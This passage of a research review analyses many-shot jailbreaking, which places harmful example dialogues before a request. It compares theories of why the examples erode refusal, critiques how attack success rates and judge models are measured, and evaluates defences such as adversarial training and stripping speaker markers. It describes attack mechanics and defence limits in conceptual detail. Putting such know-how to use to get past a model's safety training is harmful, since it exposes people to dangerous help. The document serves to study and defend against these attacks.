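In Wei and colleagues' test on the open model Vicuna, placing one refusal example before ten harmful ones lowered the attack's success rate from 87% to 59%, and adding a second lowered it only to 56%. A fixed weight for every example does not easily explain why the first refusal had such a large effect and the second such a small one, although averaging over requests of varying difficulty could distort the pattern.

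### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that earlier examples affect only the balance between the two distributions, not the answers each one produces. Dai and Patel's results contradict this. Llama often copied the format of the example answers while still refusing, so the examples had changed the refusals themselves.

The recency effect shows that the order of the examples matters, but the same assumption makes order irrelevant, because multiplying the same ratios in a different order gives the same product.

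Benign-compliance demonstrations cause another difficulty. If both distributions would answer a harmless question in the same way, the ratio is 1 and the example provides no evidence, so only the harmful examples should count. This fits OLMo but not Gemma or Llama, whose compliance fell when Dai and Patel added benign examples. We could explain the drop by supposing that friendly, harmless conversation is more typical of the safe distribution, but the theorem did not predict this.

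It is also doubtful that every example adds at least some fixed amount of evidence. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, success rose steeply between five and ten examples but hardly changed between fifteen and twenty. This could be because success had reached a ceiling or because each additional example added less evidence than the last.

### Evidence with diminishing returns

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build diminishing returns into the formula. They also include activation steering, a technique that changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. In their account, examples supply evidence and steering shifts the prior:

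log(odds of the target behaviour) = b + γN^(1−α) + am

N is the number of examples and m the strength of the steering. The constant b represents the prior, γ and a set the size of the two effects, and α, when it lies between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less. The target behaviour becomes more likely than not when the right-hand side passes zero, which happens at

N* = (−(am + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

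For example, if b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and there is no steering, the change comes at 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers this to 16, and subtracting 2 raises it to 64.

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. The team showed the model up to 128 examples in which an assistant agreed or disagreed with statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic or nihilistic one, and then measured the probability of a matching "yes" or "no". They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others. Across five personas, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98, and the predicted crossover points were almost as accurate.

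This is good evidence that examples and steering combine in a simple way. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because agreeing with an unpleasant statement is very different from helping someone carry out a harmful plan. The correlation also somewhat overstates how well the formula fits, because the probabilities ran from near 0 to near 1 along smooth S-shaped curves, and most curves of that shape correlate strongly. Bigelow and colleagues note that the formula fits averages better than individual results, and that steering had no clear effect on some models.

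Berczi and colleagues fitted this formula to Llama's adoption of a dictator's identity and also tried to reverse such a change in GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned the model on the biographical facts, then gave it examples of ordinary assistant answers. The examples restored 68% of the lost alignment score when the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the training data, but only 14% when it had been fine-tuned for five. We would expect this if fine-tuning shifts the prior and examples have to outweigh it.

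In the less heavily trained versions, however, the first four to eight of these examples made the dictator persona more common. The team suspects that the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data and triggered the persona before the content of the answers could counteract it. If so, an example's format and content can be evidence for different behaviours.

### Does a good fit show that models infer?

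Zhang and colleagues apply the evidence account directly to jailbreaks, under the name posterior reweighting. Harmful examples add to the log odds of a harmful mode, benign ones subtract from it, and examples on the same topic count for less because they are partly redundant. The probability of a harmful answer is then

p_s + (p_h − p_s) × Pr(harmful mode | examples)

where p_s and p_h are the probabilities of a harmful answer in the safe and the harmful mode. This is more realistic than assuming that the safe mode never fails.

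They fitted a logistic curve to some of their measurements and predicted the rest with an average error of about three percentage points. But the fitted curve differs from the one they derived. The derivation multiplies the number of examples by the share that are harmful, so the effect of each depends on the other. The fitted curve adds the two as separate terms, along with terms for the variety of the examples and the strength of their adversarial alterations. Its accuracy shows that a logistic curve describes these attacks well, which many theories would predict.

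Zhang and colleagues also found that two clusters described one model's internal states better than one, three or four clusters did, and they take this as support for two modes. But a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers would probably produce two clusters whatever the mechanism.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a curve from Bayes' rule and compares it with three others, including Anil and colleagues' power law, on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian curve did better at forecasting in small models trained on artificial data. When the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points, the Bayesian curve's error on the rest was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for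 the power law. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian inference but do not prove it.

Their curve still helps describe what safety training changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction training lowered the estimated prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought that behaviour back. Tests on small models suggest that the effect depends on the kind of training. Light fine-tuning on preferred text mostly changed the prior. Training that contrasts preferred with rejected answers also changed what the models had learned about each behaviour, and all four curves then fitted less well. So training can alter the unwanted behaviour itself, although the training Llama received seems to have left it intact.

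A stricter test checks for the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models a series of coin flips and had them continue it. The flips a model generates contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian learner's predictions may change within a single continuation, but their average over many continuations should equal its initial prediction.

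After 50 real flips, most models passed when they continued the sequence for 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when models continued for 100 flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

That conclusion is hard to avoid for coin flips, at least with models of that period, but it applies less directly to refusal. Unlike the order of coin flips, the order of a conversation carries information. People change how they behave, so a perfectly rational reader might give recent turns more weight. Order effects therefore rule out theories in which examples are interchangeable, including Wei and colleagues' theorem, but they don't rule out inference altogether.

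### Examples as training data

Chen and colleagues placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the model's internal activity at the final token. They plotted this activity on a two-dimensional map of ordinary harmful and benign prompts, made with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the request was in the harmful region with one example, moved steadily toward the benign side with 2, 4 and 8, and was entirely on the benign side with 16.

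We can't tell from the map whether the model had stopped recognising the harm or had only become less likely to refuse. Models normally both recognise and refuse the harmful prompts that define the map, so its axes mix recognition with refusal. Reaching the benign side also doesn't guarantee an answer. In the same study, most attacks on Qwen2.5-7B still failed with 32 examples, twice as many as it took to reach that side. Some of the movement may come just from having a long dialogue before the request. A comparison with equally long harmless dialogues could measure how much.

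Chen and colleagues explain the drift as implicit fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, gradient descent works out how to change each weight so that the answer in a training example becomes more likely, and then takes a small step in that direction. A small change in the weights causes a roughly proportional change in the model's activity. For N training examples, this gives

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σᵢ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ

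ΔZ(x) is the change in activity for the request x, and η is the size of the step. Lᵢ is the negative log-likelihood of the answer in example i, and ∇ stands for how a quantity changes as the weights change. The approximation is first-order because it leaves out effects that grow with the square of the step, which are negligible only when the step is small.

This formula describes what a small amount of fine-tuning would do. The argument relies on earlier theoretical work for the claim that examples in a prompt do the same thing. *Learning without training* (2025), for instance, shows that we can remove the context from a prompt, change the model's weights instead, and get an identical output. This change of weights is a mathematical description of what the context did, not something the model computes.

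The key step is short. Let W be a layer's weights, a its input without the examples and a + d its input with them. Then

W(a + d) = W′a, where W′ = W + (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². This holds for every d, so a shopping list placed before the request also has an equivalent change of weights. The existence of such a change therefore doesn't tell us that it resembles training on harmful answers. The change also depends on a, and so on the request, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all requests.

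Another problem with the first-order formula is that it divides by N, so 16 examples that push equally in the same direction have no more effect than one. It therefore doesn't explain why longer attacks work better, unless the step size grows with the number of examples. Chen and colleagues' formula for actual fine-tuning adds up the examples without dividing, which would give the growth they observed, but they do not reconcile the two formulas.

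The paper describes its result as a first-order approximation in some places and as a proof of functional equivalence in others. Only the weaker claim, that it is an approximation, is justified. An approximation for small changes may become inaccurate when the change is large enough to turn a refusal into an answer. Harmful examples and harmful fine-tuning may well push a model's activity in similar directions, but the formula alone does not show that they produce the same model.

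### Comparing prompts with actual fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues directly compared prompting with fine-tuning, though on harmless classification tasks. They took the original LLaMA-7B and either put up to eight examples in its prompt or fine-tuned it on the same examples. The prompted and fine-tuned models shared fewer of their ten most likely tokens than the same model did when prompted with the examples in two different orders.

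The order of the examples mattered more in prompts as well. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples at once, so it ignores their order. Two common variants can depend on order but were much less sensitive to it than prompting. Fine-tuning also needed more data. On AG News, its accuracy was 42% with 8 examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues report that prompting usually did better with few examples.

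Shen and colleagues also question how far the mathematical proofs apply to real models. Some proofs concern small networks trained only to learn from examples. Others rely on weights set by hand, and one of these requires more than 99.99% of the entries in certain matrices to be zero, far more than in LLaMA. They leave equivalence as an open hypothesis, since a restricted version might still hold for certain tasks or parts of a model.

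*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) also found that weight changes can replace examples, though the two don't behave identically. On harmless tasks, edited models given no examples performed about as well as unedited models given eight, but adding one example lowered the edited models' scores by 5 to 18 points. The paper attributes this to a component fitted to prompts without examples, so the drop may reflect the editing method rather than a basic difference between editing and prompting.

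### Refusal inside the model

Neither explanation specifies which part of the model's activity has to change before it stops refusing. The best-known candidate comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose work *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) summarises. They averaged a model's activity over harmful prompts, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

In 13 open chat models, adding this vector to the model's activity made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing its component from the activity stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. General abilities remained largely intact. The direction therefore has a causal role in refusal.

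*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that jailbreak prompts reduce activity along this direction. Whether examples act as evidence or as implicit training, they could plausibly end up lowering this refusal signal until the model answers, so the finding doesn't favour either explanation.

Later work complicates the idea of a single direction. Harmful and harmless prompts differ both in whether the model recognises harm and in whether it refuses, so subtracting their averages can combine the two signals that Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated. In a small test on 24 requests, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also found that a jailbreak could stop the model from refusing requests it had internally classed as harmful.

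*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that refusal begins to form just after the words that make a request harmful and develops over the following tokens, so the activity at the last token doesn't capture all of it. Chen and colleagues measured the drift only at that token and may have missed part of what the examples changed.

A simpler mechanism, copying, may also contribute. Halawi and colleagues (2024) studied classification prompts with false labels. Models processed true and false examples similarly in the early layers, but their predictions diverged in later layers, partly because certain attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) copied the false labels. Disabling those heads reduced the effect of the false labels. Models might similarly copy the opening words of a compliant answer. Copying can't fully explain the change in refusals, though, since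 Llama could copy those words and then refuse.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The two explanations could both be right. Inference would describe what the model computes from the examples, and something like gradient descent could be how it computes this. But specific versions of the explanations make different predictions.

One difference between the inference and training explanations is whether examples can create behaviour that the model has not already learned. They can if they work like training, but if they work as evidence, they only help the model choose among behaviours it already has. Berczi and colleagues' failed cases favour inference, because lists of cities, dishes and bird names changed models through fine-tuning but not as examples in a prompt. The comparison is not entirely fair, since fine-tuning usually goes through its data several times. A fairer test would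 fine-tune with a single pass and small steps.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reckless advice changed Gemini's behaviour when it appeared as the assistant's own replies, but hardly did when it appeared as reference documents. Inference also explains this difference more naturally than implicit training does, because an assistant's past replies are good evidence of how it will behave next and documents are not. If the model were implicitly training on the examples, we would still need to explain why it trained on the replies and ignored the documents.

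As another test, researchers could compare many copies of one harmful example with the same number of different examples on the same topic. An exact copy adds almost no new evidence, but training on it again still makes its answer more likely. Existing tests of variety also changed the topics, so they do not isolate the effect of repetition.

Examples that are surprising but irrelevant to refusal would also help. Suppose the film model's prompt shows an assistant answering harmless questions about directors, always in rhyme. Training on these examples could change the model a lot, but they give no evidence about whether the assistant reveals endings. If the model then became more willing to reveal them, the change would be hard to explain as inference.

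The order of the examples is less useful for telling the explanations apart than it seems. In the simplest version of each, order makes no difference, but each also has a variant in which recent examples count more. In the training explanation, this happens if the model trains on one example at a time. In the inference explanation, it happens if the assistant's behaviour may change.

The most direct test of implicit fine-tuning would be to fine-tune a copy of the model slightly on the harmful examples, record how its internal activity changes for a new request, and check whether putting the same examples in a prompt moves the activity in the same direction. Harmless examples of equal length would serve as a control. To test the evidence account, researchers could repeat Bigelow and colleagues' work with refusals instead of personas and check whether steering along the refusal direction changes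 the number of harmful examples needed by the amount their formula predicts.

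## How are these attacks measured, and how reliable are the figures?

An attack success rate depends on the model and its settings, the test requests, the examples and the judge. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models judge the same 900 responses. The share rated as giving harmful help ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the judge.

### The steps of an evaluation

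To test whether a dialogue full of revealed endings makes the film model give endings away, a researcher first collects test requests, perhaps for the endings of 200 films. The examples in the dialogue come from a separate set of films. If a film appeared in both, the model could copy its ending from the prompt, and the test would partly measure copying. Dai and Patel took the harmful requests in their examples from one public dataset and their test requests from three others.

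The researcher then draws several sets of examples, puts each set in several orders and runs the model on every request. The settings have to stay fixed, because even minor ones can change the result. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B in several reasonable configurations in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025). The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the numerical precision of the weights and the template that marks each speaker's turn. With no standing instruction at the start of the prompt, the rate was 47%. That attack did not use demonstrations, but a test with demonstrations involves the same settings.

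A judge decides which replies count as successes, and the researcher repeats the test without the examples. A 30% success rate is weak evidence that the examples work if the model complies with 25% of the same requests when asked directly.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, made this comparison for published jailbreaks other than long conversations. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first in plain form and then reworked by the attacks. The rate of unsafe responses rose by 7.6 percentage points, from 11.1% to 18.7%. Three of the models, including Gemma 4 31B, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. The results do not show whether these models recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the reworked requests, or gave answers that the judge failed to understand.

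### What the test sets cover

Three collections of harmful requests recur in this research:

| Test set | Size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 requests | Direct instructions on subjects such as weapons, hacking and fake news |
| HarmBench | 510 behaviours | 200 standard, 100 on copyright, 100 that depend on supplied context, 110 that combine text and images |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 requests | 10 for each of 44 topics, with 20 rewordings of every request |

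*HarmBench* (2024) reserves 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, so that researchers can avoid tuning a method on the same requests they report results for. WildGuard's test set accompanies the safety classifier of the same name. Dai and Patel used only the harmful subset of that test set, along with requests from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

AdvBench is popular but narrow. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out that all its requests are commands, although models may react differently to the same request phrased as a question. They built *SORRY-Bench* partly to correct this and to cover neglected topics such as self-harm. Test sets can also overlap. Of the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench, 26 are identical to requests in the older datasets it drew on. A researcher who takes examples from one dataset and test requests from another therefore still has to check for duplicates.

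Some of the requests used to measure these attacks are not harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 questions that Chu and colleagues had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One was about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten questions about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be acceptable. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the full set without any jailbreak, which is better evidence about the questions than about the models.

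The choice of test set can affect the results even when the model normally refuses every request in it. Bin Safi took 60 requests from the MaliciousInstruct collection and 40 from AdvBench, all of which the model refused when asked directly. Under the same attacks and the same judge, the model failed to refuse 58.1% of the time on MaliciousInstruct and 42.8% on AdvBench. Adjusting for the mix of topics reduced the gap from 15.3 points to 11.4, and with so few requests, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

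### What counts as success

A compliance rate counts a reply against the model if it doesn't refuse, even when it gives no real help. For example, if the film model invents an ending, the reply counts as compliance although it doesn't reveal the real one.

In Bin Safi's data, the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 52.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies as non-refusals but only 16.9% as harmful help. About two thirds of the non-refusals were therefore evasive or unintelligible. A compliance rate that counts these useless replies can still be used to compare prompts if their share stays about the same, but it does not show whether harmful examples also make the model's answers more detailed.

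An attack success rate can be stricter, but researchers define success differently. Xie and colleagues count a response as fulfilling a request if it contains substantial content that directly helps, even after an apology or a warning. Maple and colleagues give each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for making it easier to carry out. In most categories, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation. An attack can therefore count as successful if the response praises a crime without explaining how to commit it, or explains how while condemning it.

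When nine reviewers rated 40 responses for Maple and colleagues, they agreed more on whether a response was unsafe (agreement of 0.88) than on the two scores that make up that verdict (0.54 and 0.63).

Few evaluations check whether harmful instructions would work. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, judged fake news by whether it was plausible enough to cause harm, but for weapons and hacking they accepted any answer that supplied steps. Testing whether the steps work would take expertise in each subject, and for weapons it would be dangerous. A success rate therefore usually measures how often a model complies more than how dangerous its answers are.

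Negative log-likelihood is calculated from the probability the model assigns to a supplied answer. It needs no judge, but it does not measure how often the model would give harmful help in its own words. Many automated attacks use a related measure, the probability that the model begins its answer with a stock phrase of agreement. Beyer and colleagues note that a model can begin with such a phrase and still give a safe answer, and that a model that normally agrees in other words will look more robust than it is.

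### How well the judges do

The judging method that takes the least compute is to search each reply for phrases from a list of common refusals. A reply that contains one counts as a refusal, and any other reply counts as a successful attack. This method misses refusals in unusual wording, and it counts a reply as a refusal if the model apologises and then helps anyway. It is still in use. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied a list of 30 phrases to about 215,000 responses as its primary measure, with a language model as a second judge.

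Safety classifiers, such as WildGuard and Meta's Llama Guard, are models trained to recognise harmful text or refusals. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three people labelled responses to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts for measuring over-refusal. WildGuard's labels matched their consensus on 96.3% of the responses, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. Pairs of labellers agreed with each other on 90% to 95%. This supports Dai and Patel's use of WildGuard to detect refusals, although XSTest's short questions are very different from a prompt full of harmful examples.

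A general model can also judge responses if the evaluator gives it instructions. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o was over 96% accurate and more reliable than several alternatives, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 responses drawn at random from about 32,000. Three general models agreed with the experts on 88.5% to 97.1% of the responses, and the experts agreed with each other on 93.4%.

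Judges can easily reach high agreement when most responses are obvious refusals. In one of Bin Safi's tests, Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of 900 responses as harmful and the reference judge labelled 128 as harmful, yet the two agreed on 78% of the labels. Llama labelled most of those 128 responses as evasive, apparently because the attacks had led the attacked model to present its answers as fiction or history.

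Small judge models may miss a smaller share of harmful responses when the attack uses demonstrations. Qwen3-8B, one such judge, flagged 21 of the 30 harmful responses that followed demonstrations, but only 95 of 280 across all the attacks. The reference judge also found harmful help less often than human labellers did, in about 17% of a sample of responses from Qwen2.5-7B compared with their 27% or so.

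Wan and colleagues compared eight judges on 1,040 responses to AdvBench requests from two Llama models, under an attack that adds meaningless text to the request. One of the researchers labelled every response and counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. The table gives the results for four of the judges, with reported rates calculated from the errors:

| Judge | Successes missed | Failures counted as successes | Reported success rate |
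|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's rate is the closest of the four to the human figure, although it found only 13 of the 48 successes. The rates are close because it wrongly counted about as many failures as successes as it missed real ones. GPT-4o, given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer, matched the human labels best.

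The errors also affected comparisons between models. The human labels showed little difference between Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 wrote. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), mostly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. One person assigned all the human labels, and another labeller might have judged some responses differently, but refusals to discuss bombs are clearly harmless.

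An answer's style can also mislead judges. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style alone could increase the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Models copy the format of demonstrations, so if a judge has trouble with that format, a change in the judge's error rate could look like a change in the model's behaviour.

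### How judge errors change a success rate

Let α be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

sα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. On the first model, the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks as successes. On the second, it counts 76% and 16%. A fair comparison therefore requires both of the judge's error rates, not just its overall accuracy, for each model and, for the same reason, for each attack.

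When attacks rarely succeed, false positives can outnumber real successes. Suppose a judge is right 96% of the time on both successes and failures, and the true success rate is 2%. The measured rate will be 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 98%, or about 5.8%, and two thirds of the apparent successes will be false.

Maple and colleagues report that their judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. A judge with these error rates would flag at least 37.9% of responses, even if all of them were safe. But in the benchmark, it flagged only 11.1% without attacks and 18.7% with them. It must therefore have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses there than in the 859 human-labelled responses used to estimate its error rates, so those rates cannot be used to correct the benchmark results.

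*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more critical of automated judges. Of 6,642 responses that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, human labellers rated only 1,437 harmful. The paper gives this share as 78%, but its counts imply 22%. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance.

This is compatible with the high agreement in *GuidedBench*, which used a random sample of responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge had already rated every response as a successful attack, so the sample left out most of the obvious refusals. The paper shows that judges often fail on hard cases, but it doesn't measure how often they fail overall.

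Hard cases matter most when an attack makes many attempts. One attack in the study sampled up to 10,000 responses per request. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless responses. In the paper's main example, this attack had the highest success rate before the team corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

### Sampling error

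Even with a perfect judge, a different selection of requests would give a somewhat different result. For a true success rate p and n independent requests, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

on either side. At a true rate of 50%, Kim and colleagues' 50 requests give a margin of about ±14 percentage points, and Dai and Patel's 1,404 give about ±2.6. If two conditions each use a different set of 50 requests, the margin for the difference between them is almost ±20 points. Using the same requests in both conditions usually reduces it, because neither condition can get an easier set by luck.

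A measured success rate of zero is uncertain too. If the true rate were 6%, about one in 20 tests of 50 requests each would still have no successes.

Repeating a test does not replace testing more requests. Kim and colleagues ran each experiment five times, which gives 250 responses to only 50 requests. The margin of error on a measured rate of 50% would shrink to about ±6 points if a model's answers to the same request were independent of each other, but would stay at ±14 if the model always gave the same answer.

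These margins leave out variation between sets of examples, which can be considerable even in ordinary tasks. Suppose the success rate varies between example sets with a standard deviation of 5 points. A study that uses the same set for every request then has a margin of about ±10 points from this source alone, however many requests it tests. Using four sets would halve that margin. If the study drew a new set for each request, the variation would mostly average out.

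### Isolating the effect of the examples

A higher success rate with examples than without them does not show which feature of the prompt caused the increase. Researchers can narrow it down by changing one thing at a time:

| Comparison prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Meaningless text of the same length | Whether a long prompt is enough |
| Harmless examples of the same number and length | Whether any helpful answers would have the effect |
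| The same examples in other orders | Whether the position of the examples matters |
| Other sets of harmful examples | Whether the result depends on a particular selection |
| The same examples with an ordinary opening instruction | Whether the instruction contributes to the effect |

One control is not enough. Kim and colleagues and Dai and Patel both tested harmless examples, but they reached different conclusions.

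The length should be matched in tokens, since models receive text as tokens. Matching the number of examples as well requires examples of similar length.

### Comparing figures from different studies

Most papers do not define success themselves. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on provoking harmful output from language models and found that 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge.

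Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they describe the same kind of event and each measures it accurately. They cite a paper by Huang and colleagues as failing the first condition. It reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one, but the 89% was the share of requests for which the most promising of 392 responses succeeded, whereas the older method had one response per request. If every response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

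Chouldechova and colleagues also asked Llama 2 7B each of Chu and colleagues' 160 questions 50 times without a jailbreak, at a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the questions, at least one response counted as a success, compared with the 31% that Chu and colleagues had reported for single responses. The judges were not identical and many of the questions were harmless, so the 83% figure does not measure danger, but it shows how much repeated attempts can raise the success rate without any improvement in the attack.

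Studies of many-shot jailbreaking do not share a standard judge or set of test requests. Chen and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as their main judge, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Dai and Patel used WildGuard. All three studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, but differences between their success rates could come from the judge or the requests.

Changing only the judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges on about 5.3 million responses and found that the resulting success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published success rates. They suggest that the original papers sometimes used looser definitions of success or tested older, more vulnerable models.

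The same caution applies to comparisons between versions of one benchmark. In an earlier MLCommons release, attacks added 19.8 points, compared with 7.6 in the latest. Maple and colleagues do not treat the drop as evidence that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

Comparisons within one study are usually more reliable because the requests and the judge stay the same. They can still mislead if the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another. Beyer and colleagues recommend using more than one judge and checking about 100 responses by hand whenever the attack or defence is new.

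### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses prompts that researchers chose in advance, whereas a real attacker can read a refusal, change the prompt and try again. Researchers also usually average the success rate over several sets of examples, which estimates how often an attacker would succeed with a set picked at random. An attacker who can try many sets needs only one that works, so the highest success rate among the sets may be more relevant than the average.

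A model can also learn to resist the test without becoming much safer. Beyer and colleagues describe a defence whose developers trained the model against one automated attack. The model held up fairly well against other attacks that tried to make it open its reply with the same words, but it remained vulnerable to one in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret to make such specialised training harder, but its benchmark uses only known methods, which do not adapt during the test.

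A high success rate in a fixed test is good evidence of a weakness, but a low rate shows only that the chosen prompts mostly failed. Adaptive tests give stronger evidence of resistance, but the judge's errors matter more in them, because an attack that receives feedback from a judge may learn to satisfy the judge without getting more harmful help from the model. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the harmfulness of the responses, as judged by people, stayed roughly level while the automated attacks refined their prompts.

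## Which defences work, and at what cost?

Developers can train a model to resist harmful demonstrations, change the prompt before it reaches the model, adjust the model's internal activity while it runs, or check the conversation with separate classifiers. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) divides defences by stage similarly, but adds a category for systems that inspect and revise a finished answer. Researchers have tested training and prompt changes directly against many-shot jailbreaking. The evidence for classifiers comes mostly from other attacks, but includes thousands of hours of human attempts to break them.

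### Training on the attack

The obvious remedy is to train a model to answer safely when it sees the attack. Anil and colleagues did this with prompts containing one to ten demonstrations. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, and they trained the model to give a harmless final answer in all eight combinations. They then tested it with up to 30 demonstrations.

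Training made a harmful answer less likely, but further demonstrations raised its likelihood about as steeply as before. In the power law, C rose, α hardly changed, and the floor, K, did not change significantly.

Reinforcement learning gave the same result. The team started with a version of Anthropic's Claude Instant that had not yet had this training, replaced the usual harmful requests with many-shot attacks, and penalised harmful answers. Using these attacks for up to half of the training prompts made no qualitative difference.

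Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reached the opposite conclusion about the exponent from the earlier paper, which Panickssery had also worked on. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks ending in a safe answer, ordinary chats, and number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples. They also tested a simpler defence, in which the service strips any special speaker markers from user input so that an invented conversation history arrives as plain text.

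The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the longest attacks, which had 28 demonstrations for the third source of requests and 48 for the others:

| Attack | No defence | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
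| Harmful requests, third source | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Removing the markers stopped nearly all the harmful answers, but not the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this is partly because the 8-billion-parameter model is weak and may not have recognised the plain text as a dialogue. A stronger model might recognise it and follow the examples.

Fine-tuning also flattened the curve. For insults, the slope on the logarithmic plot went from −0.013 to 0.001, so more demonstrations no longer helped the attack. For harmful requests from the source used in training, the slope stayed negative, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would begin to work at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this out of reach because, by their account, the model's context window is 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama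 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attack of that size would fit.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their better result to training examples that presented the dialogue without the standard markers. Prompt length may be just as important. They trained on attacks with up to 65 demonstrations and tested with no more than 48, whereas Anil and colleagues trained with up to ten and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery's results show that training can protect a model at prompt lengths used in training, even when the harmful requests come from a new source, but not that the protection extends to much longer prompts.

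The type of training also affects what a model takes from harmless examples. Dai and Patel compared three versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, one released after each stage of its later training. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers. The second was direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The third was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

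After the first stage, benign-compliance demonstrations raised compliance with harmful requests. Their regression coefficient, β₂, was +0.092, so adding 31 benign examples to a prompt that had none would raise compliance from 50% to 58%. After the second stage, the coefficient was −0.011 and no longer significantly different from zero, and it remained non-significant after the third.

One plausible explanation is that the first version had learned general helpfulness and refusal as parts of one disposition, and that seeing rejected answers helped separate them. But the comparison covers only one model family, and the stages differ in their data as well as their method. It also covers only harmless examples, and harmful ones still raised compliance in the finished model.

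### Training a model to state the intent

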